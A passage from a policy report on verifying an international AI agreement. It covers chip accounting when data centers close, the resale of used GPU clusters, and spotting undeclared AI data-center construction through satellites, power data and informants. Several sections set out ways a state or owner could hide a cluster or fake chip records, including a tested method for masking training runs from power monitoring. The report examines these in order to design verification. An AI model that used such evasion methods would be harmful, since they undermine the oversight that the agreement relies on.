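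An AI agreement could adopt the first two stages almost unchanged, with chips in place of nuclear material. The third is harder to copy because a data hall's essential equipment includes its substation and cooling plant, which the owner would need to run ordinary servers. If owners had to destroy this equipment to take a hall off the register, few would do so.

A milder rule could release a hall once inspectors had confirmed that the chips were gone. The owner would have to declare any decision to bring AI chips back, and inspectors could keep the right to visit for a few years. Scher and colleagues would end monitoring of a chip factory after a supervised closure, but their article on clusters has no similar provision for a data center.

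### Withdrawal and restart under American chemical rules

In the United States, a chemical facility can leave the register easily, but returning is slow. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sets out the rules in *Activities Involving Schedule 1 Chemicals*, which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. Schedule 1 is the Convention's most tightly controlled group of chemicals and includes nerve agents. Companies may make small amounts of these chemicals for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes.

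A facility can withdraw its initial declaration at any time by notifying BIS in writing. After that, it may not make more than 100 grams of these chemicals in a calendar year. If it plans to exceed that amount again, it counts as a new facility and must file a declaration with a current technical description at least 200 days before production starts. Inspectors may make an initial visit within 200 days of the filing.

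It makes sense to treat a restarted AI site as new, because the old filing may describe chips and cables that are no longer there. But an owner should not be able to leave the register just by sending a letter. The withdrawal provision requires no inspection, so under the same rule an AI owner could withdraw with all its chips still in place.

The long wait would discourage owners from withdrawing if they expected to restart. At the chip price and four-year working life used earlier, 20,000 H100s lose about $85 million in value over 200 days. Most owners would rather stay on the register, which would suit inspectors. But an owner that had already withdrawn would have a strong reason to restart secretly. A 60-day wait would cost about $25 million, making a secret restart less tempting.

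### Why chips need their own accounts

A reactor vessel is too large, specialised and radioactive to install in another plant. After a reactor closes, the IAEA can follow the nuclear material to its new location and pay less attention to the discarded equipment. Enrichment plants are a partial exception. Iran said in 2009 that some of the equipment at Fordow had come from Natanz.

AI chips are both a site's essential equipment and what an AI agreement counts. They sit in servers that a new owner can install in another data hall. The records of a site's chips should therefore stay open after the site's own file is closed.

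In October 2026 the American reseller Core 4 Solutions offered a whole used cluster on eBay for $59.7 million. TechRadar's *eBay lists a $60 million AI supercomputer with 9,600 Nvidia A100 GPUs* describes 300 racks with 9,600 A100s, the NVIDIA generation before the H100, and an option for free FedEx delivery. The seller said the racks came from a large cloud environment and still worked. Soha's *Cụm máy tính AI gần 1.550 tỷ đồng được rao bán* reports that the seller closed the listing on 28 October because the equipment was no longer available. Mint's *IT hardware reseller lists GPUs from decommissioned Nvidia supercomputer on eBay* found no confirmation of a sale, so the chips' present location is unclear.

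An A100 has a peak rating of 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the 9,600 chips come to about 3,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 190 times MIRI's threshold. But a single rack of 32 comes to only about 10, so 300 separate buyers could each take one without acquiring a covered cluster. MIRI's proposed memory limit would not cover these racks either, because 32 of the chips have exactly the 1,280 GB that it allows.

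Scher and colleagues' draft is unclear about how closely states should track "loose" chips, meaning those outside registered clusters. Article V requires notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, but the commentary says the draft does not require every sale to be registered. One reason it gives is that few loose chips should remain after states have catalogued their clusters. That would be less likely if owners sold old clusters one rack at a time. The draft should state explicitly that its notice requirement covers these sales.

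### How long chips stay in service

How often chips change hands depends partly on how long their first owners keep them. SiliconANGLE describes six years as the emerging accounting standard for useful life. *GPU Useful Life*, a set of notes on company filings, reports that Amazon shortened its figure for servers from six years to five in January 2025, citing the pace of AI development. Meta lengthened its figure to five and a half years the same month.

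The investor Michael Burry thinks companies overestimate the useful life of their AI hardware. He estimated that this would lead large technology companies to understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Fortune, 2025). The research firm Alpine Macro replied that such fears were overstated, partly because new software can improve the performance of five-year-old A100s. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, supports Burry's view and argues that the real useful life is much shorter than the life companies assume in their accounts.

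This dispute is mainly about when a chip stops earning enough money. A chip that is no longer profitable can still run a prohibited job, so a register should track it for as long as it works. Microsoft's cloud service offers some evidence of how long that is. In 2023 it retired machines with NVIDIA chips launched between 2014 and 2016. Ornncompute's *On GPU Depreciation* infers from this that the machines were in service for seven to nine years. That is probably too long for many of them, because it counts from the chips' launch and Microsoft may have installed them later. Still, the H100s that xAI installed in Memphis in 2024 could plausibly be working in the early 2030s.

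### Where retired chips go

SiliconANGLE describes companies keeping some older chips for lighter work. Others go to smaller cloud companies, according to Hashrate Index, a vendor's blog with a commercial interest in the subject. A public market is also developing, and SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reported the opening of one resale platform in July.

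Demand for AI chips may not keep up with supply. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* reports that H100 rental prices fell from more than $8 an hour to about $2.50. Weak demand would leave more chips in warehouses or with recyclers and make an undeclared cluster cheaper to assemble.

In *AI's GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem*, Vincent (2026) reports that Linda Li of the hardware recycler Re-Teck argues companies should plan the next use of AI hardware before first deploying it. An AI agreement could ask for such a plan in the detailed filing, but the owner would need to be able to change it years later.

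### Moving and destroying chips

The procedure below combines the MIRI draft's requirements with the serial-number checks and seals described earlier.

1. The owner gives at least 14 days' notice and names the destination, and the treaty's technical body approves the move.
2. Inspectors check every serial number against the register while the servers are still running and can report their electronic identifiers.
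3. Workers pack the servers into containers, and inspectors seal them.
4. At the declared destination, inspectors check the seals and read the serial numbers again before the agency transfers the chips to that site's account.
5. If nobody will reuse a chip, inspectors record its number, watch its destruction and issue a certificate.

For a transfer between countries, Scher and colleagues propose that both states coordinate the route, custody and receipt with the technical body. In an emergency, such as a fire, the owner could move the chips first. The state would report the move as soon as practicable, and the body would check it afterwards.

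The IAEA's glossary lists several ways to hide missing nuclear material that would also work with chips. A plant may exaggerate what it has shipped or thrown away, borrow material from another site during an inspection, or replace real items with dummies. An AI operator could record working chips as scrap or ship empty server cases. Borrowed chips would be easier to detect, because the same serial number would appear at two sites.

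Scrap is probably the weakest point, because inspectors cannot read a dead chip's electronic identifier and have to rely on its markings. Scher and colleagues would count broken and surplus chips as working until the technical body had arranged for their destruction to be certified. They would also ban salvaging or reselling parts without permission. The ban would cost recyclers some income, but it would stop owners from writing off chips that need only a simple repair.

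Inspectors rely on samples at working sites, but checking every chip is reasonable during a closure. Workers have to handle every server anyway, so a full count adds relatively little work. With sampling, inspectors would have to check about 3,200 of 20,000 chips to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 17 dummies.

### A site that closes with 20,000 chips

Suppose a site closes with 20,000 H100s on the register. After the last delivery, the agency compares the closed site's serial numbers with those from the receiving sites and the destruction certificates.

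| Outcome | Chips | Share of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| Received at declared sites | 18,600 | 93% |
| Destroyed under inspection | 900 | 4.5% |
| Missing | 500 | 2.5% |
| Total | 20,000 | 100% |

A gap of this size can be normal at a nuclear plant that handles gas or powder. Between November 2008 and October 2009, the IAEA's figures for Natanz showed 518 kg more uranium hexafluoride entering the process than leaving it, or about 5% of the feed. The IAEA found this "not inconsistent" with the plant's design, because the difference was mainly material still held in the equipment. Chips are separate, individually numbered items, so their account should balance exactly.

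The 500 missing chips are also about thirty times the 16-chip threshold. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 500 chips could reach the prohibited 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 23 days, compared with two years for 16 chips.

An agreement should therefore measure a loss by the number of chips, not by their share of the stock. The IAEA takes a similar approach with its *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make an explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kg, however much a plant holds. Under an agreement with a threshold of 15,000 H100-equivalents, 500 chips missing from one closure would be less alarming, but the same loss at thirty closures would add up to 15,000 chips.

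The owner may have an innocent explanation, such as having returned faulty chips under warranty without correcting the register. The supplier's records could confirm this. Until someone explains the gap, the 500 chips should stay on the owner's account, and operators of every declared site should check new arrivals against the 500 serial numbers. If a separate landlord owns the empty hall, the agency could still release it, because the landlord may never have controlled the chips.

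## Finding construction that was not declared

A filing deadline has little force if nobody notices when a state misses it. But a large undeclared cluster needs a building, electricity and cooling, and people outside the project can see some of the construction. How early they notice depends mainly on the size of the site and how hard its owner tries to hide it.

### Signs at each stage of building

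The table lists the main signs in roughly the order they appear. Where it names no site, the timing is a rough estimate.

| Sign | When it appears | Who could notice | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land deal, power contract | Often a year or more before operation | Land registry, utility | Factory, ordinary data center |
| Permits | Months to a year or more before | Local officials, the public | The same |
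| Ground clearing, new roads | 20 months before at Horinger, 4 at Colossus | Satellite analysts | Almost any large building |
| Building workers | From the start of construction | Residents, job websites | Almost any large building |
| Substation, cooling plant | Usually several months before | Satellite analysts | Ordinary servers, cryptocurrency mine |
| Chip shipments | About three weeks before at Colossus | Suppliers, customs officers | Spares, resale |
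| Heat, steady power use | From commissioning | Thermal satellites, utility | Ordinary servers, cryptocurrency mine |
| Network traffic | From the first jobs | Telecoms companies | Ordinary cloud services |

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates the first land clearing at Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia to 8 October 2023 and the first working building to 11 June 2025. The analysts concluded that the building was running from its completed structure and from coloured streaks on some of its cooling fans, which moving blades leave in a satellite image. For later buildings they also looked for cars parked outside and water vapour above the cooling towers.

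In *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, Janosov detected the start of construction at 19 sites by measuring vegetation changes in free satellite images. But he studied known data centers, which is easier than searching a whole country for unknown ones.

Paper records can provide the first lead. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a proposal modelled on anti-money-laundering checks, suggests combining permits, grid connection requests, job adverts, water use and satellite images. Searching for "data center" would miss some records because local documents may say "data processing" or "technology campus" instead. Tom's Guide's *How to tell if Big Tech is secretly building* notes that these terms do not mean anyone is hiding something.

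Company announcements are less reliable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of a 100 MW site at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with statements by its developer, Khazna. In April 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. The steel did not appear to be nearing completion until August, although Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Images from May 2024 already showed fenced construction yards, five months before Khazna announced the project.

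### How large a site has to be

A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs 14 MW at 1.4 kW a chip. With Epoch AI's usual allowances for cooling and other equipment, the whole site would need 17 to 20 MW. The table gives the power for the chips alone and MIRI's size judgements, described at the start of this report.

| H100s | Power | Cooling equipment outside | MIRI authors' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | Large cooling towers or rows of chillers | Easy to find |
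| 10,000 | 14 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as at a hotel | Unclear |
| 100 | 0.14 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Difficult below this size |

These judgements are not based on tests. For the largest sites, the notes to the treaty draft on the If Anyone Builds It website cite their physical footprint, their power draw and the fact that many are publicly reported. For smaller sites, the notes rely on governments searching their own territory through sales records, compulsory reporting and interviews with technicians. The notes acknowledge that this may not be enough if a government deliberately undermines the search.

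One small test gives some support to the 10,000 figure. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports results from a program by Joshua Clymer that identifies data centers in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four misses are too few to establish where detection starts to fail. The paper also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters in a wide search. If a program checked 100,000 buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of those that were not data centers, inspectors would have about 1,000 false leads.

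Cooling equipment probably explains the result. A site with 10,000 H100s could fit into about 2,000 square metres, but it would need cooling equipment normally found on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container.

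Utility records also become less useful for finding smaller data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount. An agency could check that many one by one. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary commercial customers also use about 0.1 MW.

Newer chips need less power for the same computation, so a cluster of a given capacity will also become harder to find. The 21 MW needed for 15,000 H100s falls to about 12 MW at the efficiency of the B200s added to Colossus. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that performance per watt improves about 1.6 times a year. Another year at that rate would reduce the power needed to about 8 MW, below the smallest size at which Clymer's program has worked. Drafters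 who set a threshold at the smallest cluster satellites can find today should therefore expect to need other evidence soon.

### Evidence from the supply chain

Chip sales can reveal hardware that satellites miss. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, Epoch AI attributed 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

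That number is a loose upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, since a million chips would be more than four times the number in Colossus. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Matching sales to declared sites would tighten the limit, and the serial-number accounts described in the previous section would make this easier.

Epoch AI's list of sites is also incomplete. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that the list covered 44% of global AI computing capacity in September 2026 and 46% (90% confidence interval 30% to 79%) by 3 December. The missing sites are not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024.

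### When the owner tries to hide

All these estimates become less certain if the owner conceals the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can then rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they expect a site at the top of that range to be hard to hide.

In August 2024, Wasil and colleagues surveyed ways to detect undeclared data centers and ways to evade detection. They suggest that an owner could hide a data center's power use by building the data center inside a power plant, pay through shell companies, or avoid customs records by using domestically made chips. Scher and Thiergart add that a state might generate the power secretly. They estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, and some naval reactors can supply more.

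Some ordinary data center designs are already hard to recognise. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as racks draw more power.

People who work on a project may be the best source of information about undeclared construction. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence stronger methods than satellite images, which they treat as a supplement. Large projects involve many potential informants. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, needs a few thousand construction workers over about two years. Many of them would know little about the chips, but they could report an unusually large power supply.

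Wasil and colleagues propose rewarding informants and cite the American securities regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. They recognise that a determined state could stop workers from contacting the agency, and suggest regular in-person interviews as a partial solution. Baker and colleagues say that how well whistleblowing works depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

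Other states may be unable to check an intelligence report, and a rival may have invented it. The agency could respond to a report by ordering its own satellite image or asking for a visit, so that other states could judge evidence the agency had collected itself.

### What images and power data leave open

Satellite images often cannot show whether a building will hold AI chips. At Horinger, builders began clearing three zones at the same time, and an analyst looking at the bare ground in 2023 could not have told them apart. Two of the zones later received the heavy cooling typical of AI work, and the third did not.

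Thermal images show that equipment is running, but not what it does. SatVu (2025), which sells such images, published one showing heat from the cooling and electrical equipment of a large bitcoin mine in Texas. Thermal images may be more useful for showing that a site is idle. In *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, SynMax, which also sells this kind of monitoring, judged that a 50 MW building at Vineland was not operating, although its cooling was installed and its reported start date had passed.

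Analysts usually have to infer which chip model a site uses. Epoch AI does this from the owner's known purchases and the site's opening date, but these would be a poor guide to a secret project. Even power estimates can be badly wrong. Epoch AI once calculated an unrealistic 1.5 GW for a building at Microsoft's Fairwater site because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

Network connections are almost impossible to see from above. Images taken before the roof goes on may show where rows of racks will stand, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so an agency should keep old images of every suspected site. But the rows do not show which racks will share a network, or whether fibre will join the hall to another.

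A power meter can help determine whether a known cluster is training a model. Training repeats the same steps, so power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this rhythm as it drifts. On simulated data with at least two meter readings a second, the program detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

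Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways to hide training, and only one worked. Varying the amount of work in each step to an extreme degree could hide training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the program still caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small experiments, this method nearly doubled the computing needed to reach the same result, and at worst more than tripled it.

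These results are encouraging, but no one has yet confirmed them at a real data center. The program only had to distinguish training from inference, the everyday use of a finished model. It did not have to find unknown sites or distinguish AI chips from bitcoin-mining hardware. It also needs a fast meter on site, so the agency would first have to find the building and gain access.

### From a first question to a finding of breach

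Koopmanschap and Barten cover detection but don't specify what should happen next. The steps below are illustrative, and a drafter could choose different time limits.

1. **Request for clarification.** The agency sends the state its evidence and asks who owns the site, what it is for and how much power it will have. The state has 10 days to answer.
2. **Visit.** If the answer leaves doubt, inspectors visit within 14 days.
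3. **Correction.** If the site should have been declared, the state files within 7 days and explains the delay.
4. **Finding of breach.** The agency's governing body decides whether the state broke the agreement and how seriously.

The time limits matter most for fast projects. At the four-month site described earlier, the outline is due on day 14 and the first racks arrive on day 101. If the agency notices the site and sends its request on day 24, the answer is due on day 34, the visit on day 48 and the correction on day 55, more than six weeks before the racks arrive. If each step took 30 days, the correction would be due on day 114, 13 days after the first racks arrive. Even with the shorter limits, the correction would be due three days after the first racks arrive if the agency discovered the site late and didn't send its request until day 73.

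Most cases should end with the correction. This can work when outsiders can check a clear rule by counting, as they did with xAI's gas turbines in Memphis. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 in April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones. It received approval for 15 permanent turbines by July, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

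A finding of breach would be appropriate if the state lied, refused a visit or repeatedly filed late. Refusal is the hardest case, because the agency may never learn what is inside the building. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define non-cooperation as a procedural violation and presume that it indicates a more serious one. The agency would then only have to prove the refusal, not that the building contained chips. A state might have a real military secret to protect, so the agreement should let it offer another way to show whether the building contains chips, such as a visit to only part of the site.

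### An undeclared building site as evidence

As with the nuclear rule, what a satellite image can prove depends on when a declaration is due. If states had to declare a cluster only when it first operated, the first building at Horinger could legally have gone undeclared for 20 months. The illustrative schedule requires an outline within 14 days of the start of work, so a filing would have been due by 22 October 2023. An image of the site after that date, with no matching filing, would have been evidence of a possible violation more than 19 months before the building could compute anything.

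Requiring early notice also makes hiding a project riskier. The owner has to conceal the construction as well as the finished cluster, and a single image or informant at any point can raise suspicion.

The main objection is that most missing filings would probably be innocent. The developer may not have a tenant yet, or a local official may not realise that a "technology campus" will hold AI chips. Suppose analysts find 200 undeclared sites in one year that look like large data centers. If 150 are for ordinary servers or cryptocurrency and 45 are AI clusters whose owners made honest mistakes, only five, or one in 40, are deliberately hidden. An agency that treated all 200 as breaches would soon lose its members' support. Disputes over a building's purpose would also be hard to settle, as they were at Fordow.

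This is a good reason to begin with a question instead of an accusation, but it doesn't justify a later trigger. An agreement could also reduce the number of unclear cases by requiring a one-line statement for every new data center above 10 MW that is not meant to hold an AI cluster. There are perhaps 1,300 data centers of that size worldwide, so the paperwork would be manageable. An owner who changed plans would have to tell the agency before ordering AI chips. If inspectors found racks of AI chips without that notice, the state could not easily claim that it had forgotten to file.
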